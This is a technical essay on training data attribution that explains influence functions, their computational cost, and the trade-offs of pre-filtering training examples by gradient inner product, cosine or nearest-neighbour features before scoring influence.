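# Filtering training examples by gradient similarity before computing influence: cost, recall and stability

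## What influence functions compute, and why a whole training set is costly to score

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Given one output, such as a classifier's label for a photograph or a language model's answer to a prompt, an attribution method scores every training example by how much it contributed to that output. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data and the sources of unwanted behaviour.

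Influence functions are among the most widely studied attribution methods. They began in robust statistics in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning. On a large model, scoring a whole training set for a single output can take hours or far longer. One way to reduce this time is to rank the training examples with a faster method and run the influence calculation only on the top of the ranking. Gradient similarity is a natural choice for the ranking. It measures, roughly, whether learning from a training example would push the model's parameters in the same direction as learning from the output under study. Judging this approach requires knowing what the full calculation computes and which part of it takes so long.

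### Leave-one-out retraining

Call the output under study the query: a test example or, for a language model, a prompt together with its completion. The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to delete it, train the model again from the start and see how the model's loss on the query changes. (The loss is a number for how badly the model does on an example. For a language model it is the negative log-probability of the text.) Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, $\theta^*$ for the parameters after ordinary training, and $\theta^*_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the query $q$ is then

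$$L(q,\theta^*_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^*).$$

If this is positive, the model does worse on the query without $z$, so $z$ helped.

The method needs one training run per training example. With 390,000 examples and a model that trains in an hour, that takes about 45 years of computing. The results are also noisy, since training is partly random and two retrainings can give different values for the same example.

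### The influence formula

Influence functions avoid the retraining by changing an example's weight very slightly and working out, with calculus, how the trained model would respond.

The calculation starts from the per-example gradient, $g_z = \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$, and the query gradient, $g_q = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)$. Each gradient has one number for each model parameter, which is the rate at which the loss on $z$ or $q$ changes as that parameter increases. For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient contains seven billion numbers.

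Write $\bar{L}(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which ordinary training tries to make as small as possible. Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\theta(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise

$$\bar{L}(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term exactly cancels the example's own share of the average, and $z$ is gone. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for each value of $\epsilon$

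$$\nabla_\theta \bar{L}(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Because the left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + g_z = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. This says how the parameters move. The chain rule turns it into a statement about the query: the loss on $q$ changes at the rate $-g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$ per unit of extra weight. Removing $z$ is a step of $-1/n$, so the leave-one-out effect is approximately $\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example and has no effect on a ranking. Dropping it leaves the influence score:

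$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

From here on, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example helped. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they report the effect of adding weight to an example rather than removing it, so helpful examples have negative scores in papers that follow them.

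The Hessian $H$ describes curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a small move makes the model noticeably worse on the rest of the training set, so a single example can move the parameters only a little, whereas it can move them a long way where curvature is low. Multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this by dividing the gradient's component along each eigenvector of $H$ by the curvature in that direction.

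Accounting for curvature can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, with curvature 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second and no interaction between them, and the query gradient is $(1, 1)$. Example A has gradient $(3, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 1)$. Their dot products with the query gradient are 3 for A and 1 for B, but their influence scores are $3/10 = 0.3$ for A and $1/0.1 = 10$ for B. The dot product is called the gradient inner product, and it equals the influence score with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian.

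Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining. They trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, picked a test image that the model got wrong, and took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. Logistic regression is close to the best case for the formula, though, because its training loss has a single minimum and the optimiser finds it.

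### Damping and the Gauss–Newton approximation

Neural networks break the assumptions of the derivation in two ways. They usually have many equally good parameter settings, so in some directions the training loss is flat and the Hessian has no inverse (the formula would divide by zero). Developers also seldom train a large network to a minimum, so in some directions the curvature may be negative, which makes the formula's output hard to interpret.

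Damping handles the flat directions by adding a small positive constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the toy model, $\lambda = 0.1$ leaves A's score at about 0.3 and halves B's from 10 to 5. The choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking. With $\lambda = 100$, the scores become roughly 0.027 for A and 0.010 for B, so A ranks above B again, as it does under the gradient inner product. Heavier damping moves the influence ranking closer to this one, which ignores curvature.

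The Gauss–Newton approximation deals with negative curvature. A network's loss depends on its outputs, and its outputs depend on its parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and treats the outputs as if they were a linear function of the parameters, at least near the trained values. For the usual loss functions, $G$ then has no negative curvature in any direction, and $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. Most current work on language models therefore computes

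$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) \approx g_q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z.$$

These repairs change what the score estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proves that the damped Gauss–Newton score corresponds to starting from the trained model, changing the weight of one example, and letting the parameters adjust under a penalty for moving far and for changing the model's outputs on the rest of the data. Unlike leave-one-out retraining, this adjustment is local and does not start from scratch. An early result of Koh and Liang fits this description. They tested a small convolutional network that had not converged, with a damping constant of 0.01, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential examples. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting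 again.

Influence functions agree much less closely with full retraining. In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and compared the results with several methods' predictions for 50 queries. An influence function with a good curvature approximation reached an average rank correlation of 0.26. MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.98. So even a filter that reproduces the influence ranking accurately gives only a rough estimate of the effects of retraining.

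### The inverse-Hessian-vector product

Computing the score involves a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 14.7 million trainable parameters, which is small by present standards, the matrix has about $2 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Storing it at 16 bits per entry would take more than 400 terabytes, so nobody forms or inverts it.

The order of the multiplications in $g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$ makes the calculation possible. One first computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product $s_q = H^{-1} g_q$, then takes its dot product with each training gradient, $s_q \cdot g_z$. Because $s_q$ depends only on the query, each query needs one inverse-Hessian-vector product, however many training examples there are. The opposite order would need a separate one for every training example.

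Koh and Liang approximated $s_q$ by iteration. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the Hessian, in about the time one gradient takes, and repeating such multiplications converges on the product of the inverse Hessian and the vector. For a single parameter with curvature $h$ between 0 and 1, for example, repeating the update $r \leftarrow v + (1-h)\,r$ converges to $v/h$ using only multiplication and addition. On real networks the process often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient.

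In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues largely removed this computation by using EK-FAC. This approximation handles each layer of the network separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Fitting these matrices takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once per model and serves every later query. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as iteration and orders of magnitude faster, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

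### A gradient for every training example

The other half of the dot product is the gradient $g_z$, which is different for every training example. Computing it takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, the same work as training on that example once. Improving the curvature approximation does not reduce this work. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, also treats storing or recomputing training gradients as a bottleneck separate from curvature.

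*FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) timed influence computation on BERT, a modest-sized language model from 2018, fine-tuned on about 390,000 sentence pairs with 14.7 million trainable parameters. Finding the most influential examples for one query took more than two hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). We can estimate where the time went from the paper's other timings. When a nearest-neighbour filter cut the search to 10,000 candidates, a query took 14.7 minutes, and with 1,000 candidates it took 10.9. The extra 9,000 examples therefore added about 3.8 minutes, or 0.025 seconds each. At that rate, the full set would take around 2.7 hours. The work that does not depend on the number of candidates, mostly computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product, takes a little over ten minutes. The training gradients therefore accounted for over 90% of the time, even with a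 slow iterative method for computing that product.

Scoring a pretraining corpus is far more expensive. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing a gradient for every sequence in the corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which meant millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A naive implementation would incur that expense again for each new query.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) report a more recent measurement in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They used EK-FAC to score 100,000 documents for one query on OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. This took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs, or 0.6 GPU-seconds per document. They had cut every document to 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the search covered at most 30 million tokens. A trillion-token corpus is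 more than 30,000 times as large, and at the same rate the same machines would need nearly four years to score it for one query. Newer GPUs would shorten this, as would skipping the separate score computed for each token, but these changes are unlikely to make it thousands of times faster. Running 100 queries on each of six models took about 18 days, and the researchers did not have the compute to run more.

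Since $g_z$ does not depend on the query, an obvious thought is to compute all the training gradients once and keep them. The obstacle is their size. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes

$$7\times10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ GB},$$

and 10,000 of them take 140 terabytes, the figure that Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, give as well. Ten thousand examples would be a small fine-tuning set. Small models do not escape the problem either. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, put a GPT-2 gradient at 162 MB, so 100,000 examples would fill about 16 terabytes. Disk space is not even the binding limit, according to Grosse and colleagues, who found that loading full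 gradients from disk is slower than computing them afresh.

People who want to score every training example either compress the gradients before storing them or collect many queries and score them all in one pass over the data. The Bergson library supports both approaches. Quirke and colleagues recommend a reusable gradient store when there are many queries, while the library's streaming mode, which keeps only the scores, suits large training sets and queries chosen in advance. Neither approach helps much with a single query and a large corpus, which still require a full pass. A cruder option is to score only part of the data. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of five million sentences from their training corpus, and they acknowledge that the examples left out might have changed their results.

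### Pre-filters, recall and overlap

A pre-filter also limits the influence calculation to part of the training set, but it tries to choose that part well. It gives every training example a score that takes little compute to produce, then passes the highest-scoring examples on to the influence calculation. These examples are the retained set, and their share of the training set is the keep fraction. With a keep fraction of 1%, the full influence calculation needs gradients for one example in a hundred.

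Filtering saves compute only if scoring an example takes much less compute than calculating its gradient. This condition is hard to meet for a filter that ranks by gradient inner product. Once the full gradient $g_z$ is in memory, its dot product with $s_q$ takes no more work than its dot product with $g_q$, so a filter that computes full gradients for the whole training set has already done most of the computation it was meant to avoid.

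Two numbers describe how well a pre-filter chooses. Recall compares the retained set with the expensive ranking: it is the share of the truly top-ranked examples, by the full influence score, that the retained set contains. Overlap compares two retained sets of equal size with each other, for instance from two training runs of the same model: it is the share of examples they have in common. If $T$ is the set of the top $m$ examples by influence, and $S$ and $S'$ are two retained sets of $k$ examples each, then

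$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap S|}{m}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{k}.$$

Anders and colleagues use both formulas under the single name of agreement, at unequal and at equal depths of the two rankings.

Take ten training examples, made up for illustration, with a full influence score for each and a cheap score from two training runs:

| Example | Influence score | Cheap score, run 1 | Cheap score, run 2 |
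|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| B | 8.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| F | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| G | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| H | −0.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| I | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| J | −3.0 | −2.2 | −1.7 |

With a keep fraction of 40%, the filter retains A, C, F and H in run 1 and A, C, D and H in run 2. The top three examples by influence are A, B and C. Run 1 retains two of them, so its recall is 2/3, or 67%. The two retained sets share A, C and H, so their overlap is 3/4, or 75%. Both runs miss B, the second most influential example, so a high overlap does not mean that the filter has kept the most influential examples.

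Recall and overlap both need to be compared with chance. A filter that keeps a random 40% of the examples has an average recall of 40%, and two such random selections overlap by 40% on average. A recall of 67% is therefore a modest gain when the filter keeps 40% of the examples, but would be excellent if it kept only 1%.

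## The case for filtering by gradient inner product

Because it ignores curvature, the gradient inner product needs no Hessian, no damping constant and no inverse-Hessian-vector product, which makes it an obvious candidate for a first ranking. As a pre-filter it works like this:

1. Compute the query gradient $g_q$.
2. For every training example, compute the gradient $g_z$, or load it if it is already on disk, and take the inner product $g_q \cdot g_z$.
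3. Sort the training examples by this number and keep the top fraction $f$.
4. Run the expensive method on the retained set and rank those examples by its scores.

Step 4 cannot recover an example that step 3 wrongly discards. With 100,000 training examples and a keep fraction of 5%, the compute-intensive method scores 5,000 examples and skips the other 95,000.

### What one training step does to the query

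The inner product also has a meaning that does not depend on influence functions. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive it from a single training step. Their method, TracIn, scores a training example by how much the query's loss falls each time the model trains on that example.

Suppose gradient descent takes a step on one example $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$. The parameters move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_z$. If the step is small, the change in the query's loss is close to the query gradient times the movement:

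$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) - L(q,\theta_t) \approx g_q \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) = -\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_z.$$

So the query's loss falls by about $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_z$. Adding this up over all the steps that used $z$ gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each example gets its own term divided by $b$. Pruthi and colleagues checked the small-step approximation on 100 test images, using a small network trained on handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step. The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update, so an exact derivation for Adam would need a different product.

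Nobody keeps the parameters from every step of a long training run. The practical version of TracIn therefore uses $k$ saved checkpoints and pretends that each training example came up once between one checkpoint and the next:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}).$$

The gradient inner product at the trained model is this sum with a single checkpoint.

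The toy model from the previous section shows how the inner product differs from influence. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on example A lowers the query's loss by about 0.03 and one step on example B by only about 0.01, yet B had by far the higher influence score. The inner product measures a step's immediate effect, while influence measures what remains after the parameters have settled again under the pull of all the other examples. That pull is strong in the direction A moves the parameters. An inner-product filter finds examples with large immediate effects, so its recall depends on how often those examples also have large lasting effects.

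The best-known test of TracIn is weaker evidence for a filter than it appears. Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first 20% of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions restricted to the last layer. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so this test shows that mislabelled images have large gradients. It does not measure whether inner products match training examples to the right queries.

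*Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) reports a closer test, in which classifiers of offensive language were trained on 1,000 sentences with 30% of the labels flipped. In each of ten rounds, the method found the three training sentences whose gradients were most similar to that of each misclassified validation sentence, then relabelled the 20 training sentences found most often. With T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, flipping the labels cut average precision from 0.97 to 0.45 on one dataset. The gradient method raised it to 0.76, while choosing the 20 sentences by the similarity of their text embeddings gave 0.39. A sentence's gradient depends on its label as well as its text, while its embedding depends only on the text, which probably explains much of the gap.

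Gradients can also group examples that share no vocabulary. Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, found that training pairs for a translation model had similar gradients when the "translation" was a copy of the source sentence, even if the sentences had different words. These results are for gradient scores used on their own, so they make it plausible that a gradient filter would keep useful examples but do not measure its recall against a compute-heavy second stage.

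### Storing the gradients in an index

Step 2 of the procedure can use gradients already stored on disk. In an appendix, Pruthi and colleagues propose computing every training example's gradient at each checkpoint in advance, concatenating each example's $k$ gradients into one vector, and loading these vectors into a nearest-neighbour library. A new query then needs only its own $k$ gradients and a lookup. To save space, they suggest first shrinking the gradients by random projection.

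One inner product between the long vectors can reproduce the whole sum over checkpoints if each piece carries the square root of its learning rate:

$$v(z) = \big[\sqrt{\eta_1}\,g_z^{(1)},\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\eta_k}\,g_z^{(k)}\big], \qquad v(z)\cdot v(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\, g_z^{(i)}\cdot g_q^{(i)}.$$

*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this weighting, with normalised vectors so that the product is a cosine. The Bergson library, by Quirke and colleagues, provides a modern version of the index. It can search stored gradients exactly or with FAISS, an approximate search library that is faster on large collections.

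Pruthi and colleagues meant the lookup to give the final answer. It becomes a pre-filter if we then pass the retrieved examples to a more computationally demanding method.

### Inner product or cosine

The inner product equals $\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the query gradient $g_q$ and the training gradient $g_z$, so it depends on the length of the training gradient as well as its direction. The length of the query gradient is the same for every training example and does not affect the ranking. Suppose the query gradient is $(1,1)$ and two training gradients are $(30,-20)$ and $(2,2)$. The inner products are 10 and 4, so the first example ranks higher, even though its gradient has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the query gradient and the second points in exactly the same direction as the query gradient.

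Mislabelled and unusual examples often have long gradients because the model's loss on them is still high, so they can rank near the top for almost any query. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this in *RelatIF*, using influence scores with curvature rather than plain inner products. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.511. When they divided each score by a measure of the training image's effect on the model as a whole, the lists contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

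Barshan and colleagues give two versions of the divisor, $\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$ and, in effect, $\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z}$. With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, both reduce to $\lVert g_z\rVert$, and dividing the inner product by $\lVert g_z\rVert$ gives the same ranking as the cosine. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the gradient cosine because, in earlier tests of similarity-based explanations, it did best at giving different answers when the model's weights were random and at ranking examples from the query's own class and subclass first.

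Whether to pre-filter by inner product or cosine similarity depends on the second stage. The influence score is proportional to the length of the training gradient $g_z$, so if the second stage computes plain influence, a cosine filter risks discarding long-gradient examples that would score highest. If the user wants examples specific to the query, it makes more sense to normalise in both stages.

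Longer text can also produce larger or smaller gradients. Lam and colleagues report that gradients grow with the length of the target sentence. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports that, in a language model with seven billion parameters, they shrink as the number of label tokens rises. A likely reason for the difference is that some training code sums the loss over tokens and some averages it. Both papers normalise the gradients.

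The choice between the inner product and the cosine may matter little in some settings. In the experiments with flipped labels, both restored about the same amount of performance, though the inner product's results varied slightly more between runs. That comparison used one small model and one dataset. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) takes an intermediate approach for a related score, replacing one of its factors $x$ with $\log(1+|x|)$ and keeping the sign, so that very large values still count for more but cannot dominate.

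### Which checkpoints and which parameters

Gradients at the end of training are small and can be noisy, because the loss has flattened out. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints helped, especially ones from periods when the loss was falling quickly. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images they found also varied by checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th.

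Each extra checkpoint, however, adds another gradient per training example, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that people often use only the last checkpoint for this reason. Some evidence suggests that one is enough for fine-tuning. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* saved a checkpoint every ten steps and found that gradient directions changed a lot early on, then quickly stabilised. A pre-filter also has a narrower purpose than TracIn, so if the second stage computes influence at the final model, it is natural to rank examples by that model's gradients, even if earlier checkpoints give a better picture of training.

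The choice of parameters can matter more. Lam and colleagues planted errors in the training data of a German–English translation model, such as "January" as the translation of "August", and used the model's resulting mistakes as queries. Among the top 1% of training examples by gradient cosine, the share with planted errors was 0.85 when they used only the parameters that represent source words, 0.72 with the output layer, and 0.50 with the full model. Output-layer gradients responded mainly to the target sentence, with an average similarity of 0.428 for pairs with the same target and a random source, and 0.021 for pairs with the same source and a random target. Using more parameters is therefore not always better, at least for finding planted errors. Agreement with a compute-intensive influence score could follow a different pattern.

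A large advantage of the output layer is that its gradient needs no backward pass. For a single predicted token, this gradient is the outer product of two vectors available from the forward pass: the final hidden state and the error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of their hidden states multiplied by the dot product of their errors, and both are short computations. *LESSER* (2026) recommends selecting training data with output-layer gradients instead of full gradients because they need less compute, and it judges them by the performance of models trained on the selected data.

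### Keeping one end of the ranking or both

Pruthi and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. A one-sided filter, which keeps only the top of the ranking, discards the strongest opponents. In the previous section's table of ten examples, J was the most harmful, with an influence score of −3.0. It also had the lowest filtering score in both runs, so a one-sided filter would discard it first.

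Someone looking for harmful data can fill half of the retained set from each end of the ranking, or sort by absolute value. If the gradients are indexed, a second lookup using $-g_q$ finds the opponents.

Whether harmful examples are opponents depends on the query. Examples that taught the model a bad output have positive scores when that output is the query, since training on them made it more likely, but they tend to have negative scores when the query is the correct output. Lam and colleagues tried both. With the faulty translation as the query, planted errors made up 0.85 of the top 1% of positive scores, as above. With the corrected translation, they made up 0.93 of the most negative 1%.

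The filter may also predict influence better at one end of the ranking than at the other. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that gradient similarity and influence agreed strongly on the worst examples but only at near-chance levels on the best.

### The cost of the first stage

The main objection to this filter is the cost of its first stage, which needs a gradient for every training example.

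To see how much the filter can save, count cost in gradients, where one unit is the work of computing one training example's gradient. Suppose the expensive method costs $E$ units per example and the training set has $n$ examples. Scoring everything costs $nE$. Filtering first costs $n$ for the first stage and $fnE$ for the second. The speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{nE}{n + fnE} = \frac{E}{1+fE}.$$

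This leaves out the work that depends only on the query, such as the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which both routes need.

| Second-stage cost per example, $E$ | Keep 1% | Keep 5% | Keep 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 33 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |

Plain influence, in the first row, needs one gradient per example. Ranking by $g_q \cdot g_z$ first needs the same gradients, so a filter that keeps 5% of examples and computes their gradients again is about 5% slower. Storing the first-stage gradients avoids this extra work, but the speed-up is then exactly 1, and the filter only adds a chance of losing important examples.

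Min and colleagues took 2.2 days to compute TracIn scores with a language model of 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens, but less than a tenth of a second to evaluate 100,000 candidate subsets of the data using the stored scores. Grosse and colleagues, who worked with much larger models, avoided most of this computation by filtering on matching words first and computing gradients only for the 10,000 best matches.

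### When the filter saves time

Under this formula, the speed-up is always less than both $1/f$ and $E$, so a large speed-up requires both a small retained set and a compute-intensive second stage.

Some attribution methods need many gradients per example. SOURCE, which approximates training by dividing it into a few segments, uses gradients from each segment. In the comparison by Quirke and colleagues, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the results of retraining, against 0.26 for influence functions with EK-FAC. With five segments, a filter that keeps 5% of examples would make the per-example work about four times faster.

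*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) is a more extreme case. It tests whether an example's effect stands out from the randomness of training. In experiments on a language model with eight billion parameters, it compared gradients at 100 checkpoints. The algorithm also calls for gradients from an auxiliary model, which would bring the total to about 200 per example. A filter that keeps 5% of examples would then make f-INE about 18 times faster.

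The same experiments show that such a filter could lose many relevant examples. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set and looked for them with f-INE and with LESS, a selection method that averages gradient cosines over checkpoints. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions with f-INE and 44% with LESS. A LESS pre-filter that kept 20% of the data would therefore have discarded more than half of them. One subtly slanted instruction scored 2.64 with f-INE but 0.04 with LESS, because its gradient was unusually similar to the query's at some checkpoints and the averaging hid this. A method that takes more compute is worth running when it finds examples that gradient similarity misses, but a gradient filter is most likely to discard those same examples.

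When the second stage is retraining, $E$ is at least the size of the training set and the speed-up is almost $1/f$. In the previous section's example, a filter that kept 100 examples would cut leave-one-out retraining from 45 years to just over four days. Koh and Liang already used these two stages in their check on handwritten digits, where they chose the 500 images by influence score and measured their effects by retraining.

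*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the training data and normally require many retrainings. For each query, the method considers only a small support set, such as the training points that fall in the same leaf of a decision tree as the query. The paper proves that the error is at most half the total strength of the interactions between the scored example and the points left out. That bound could also cover a set chosen by gradients, but only if the discarded examples interact weakly with the retained ones. A small inner product with the query does not show that they do.

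Filtering saves no compute with MAGIC. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that differentiating through a training run takes about as much compute as the training itself. Doing this once gives the influence of every training example on the query, so scoring 5% of the examples takes as much compute as scoring all of them.

Stored gradients change the arithmetic, because the cost of computing them is spread over many queries. For $Q$ queries the speed-up becomes

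$$\frac{QE}{1+QfE}.$$

With 100 queries, a 5% filter and $E=1$, this is about 17. The stored gradients must be compressed to fit on disk. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores 64 numbers per layer for each document, instead of the 1,024 an ordinary projection would take. The second stage can then recompute full-size gradients for the retained set and correct some of the compression errors. The gain depends on queries arriving one at a time. If they are all known in advance, one pass over the training set can score every query with full-size gradients, and the filter is again slower. Another alternative to the filter is to skip the second stage and apply the curvature correction directly to the compressed gradients.

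The remaining way to save time is to make the first stage faster. If it takes $c$ units of compute per example instead of 1, the speed-up is $E/(c+fE)$. A filter that uses only output-layer gradients skips most of the backward pass, which takes roughly twice the work of a forward pass, so its $c$ is about one third. With $E=1$ and a keep fraction $f$ of 5%, this filter makes even plain influence about 2.6 times faster. Min and colleagues needed 0.27 days to build their features from hidden states and output errors, about an eighth of the time for TracIn. *Influcoder* (2026) goes further and trains a small text encoder to imitate a language model's gradient rankings, so scoring a large pool no longer requires a gradient for each example.

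### Existing systems

No published system seems to rank a training set by gradient inner product and then rescore the top examples with a more compute-intensive influence method, so there is no established figure for what fraction to keep. Existing systems mostly use gradients only after another method has chosen the candidates. In *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first retrieved documents with BM25, a standard word-matching score, and then ranked them by inner products of last-layer gradients. They say they did this for efficiency. On eight classification tasks, models trained on their smallest selection scored 84.1 on average, against 82.9 for models trained on an equally large selection made by text retrieval alone. *Select or Project?* (2026) also uses BM25 to choose candidates, so that fewer gradients need to be computed. *Fast Data Attribution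 for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) draws its candidates from each query's nearest neighbours.

Text filtering comes first because matching words takes far less computation than computing a gradient. A gradient filter can then narrow the candidates before the final scoring. Suppose a text filter picks 10,000 candidates from a corpus of any size, gradient inner products cut these to 500, and a method that takes $E=50$ gradient computations per example scores the rest. The total is $10{,}000 + 500 \times 50 = 35{,}000$ gradient computations, compared with 500,000 for scoring all 10,000 candidates with the final method. However, this pipeline computes gradients only for examples that pass the text filter.

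## The case for filtering on text or features

Comparing texts or feature vectors avoids the gradient that a gradient filter must compute for every training example. The first-stage compute $c$ in the previous section's formula, $E/(c+fE)$, falls close to zero, and the speed-up approaches $1/f$ for any second stage. Keeping 5% of the examples makes even plain influence about 20 times faster to compute.

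Filtering saves computation, but it is useful only if the examples that resemble the query include those that would rank highest by influence. Researchers have measured resemblance by shared words, by distance between the model's internal features, and by distance between embeddings from a separate model.

### Nearest neighbours in the model's final layer

Guo and colleagues built FASTIF's filter on final representations, the vectors a neural network computes from its inputs just before making a prediction. For each query, they used the FAISS search library to find the $k$ training examples whose vectors were closest to the query's in Euclidean distance, and calculated influence only for those.

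The filter needs one forward pass per training example, and the resulting vectors can be reused for every later query. In a version of BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters, each vector has 768 numbers and takes about 1.5 KB at 16 bits per number, compared with 29 MB for a gradient over those parameters. The vectors for all 390,000 training examples fit in about 0.6 GB, while the gradients would take more than 11 TB.

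A nearest-neighbour filter resembles one that uses output-layer gradients, whose inner product combines the similarity of two hidden states with the similarity of two errors. The nearest-neighbour filter roughly keeps the hidden states and drops the errors, which depend on the labels. Two training examples with the same text and opposite labels therefore get the same rank, although one may help the query and the other harm it. The advantage is that a single search can find both helpful and harmful examples. However, the filter also does not distinguish an example that the model already fits almost perfectly, whose gradient is close to zero, from one with a large loss, so it can fill the retained set with close neighbours that have hardly any influence.

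Guo and colleagues tested the filter on a BERT classifier fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For 100 queries, half of which the model had classified correctly, they computed influence for the entire training set and measured recall, the share of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 examples that the filter had kept. When they ranked examples by absolute influence, recall was close to 60% with 50,000 examples kept and close to 20% with 5,000. This was much better than random selection, whose recall they put at 15% and 1.5% (dividing the number kept by the size of the training set gives 13% and 1.3%).

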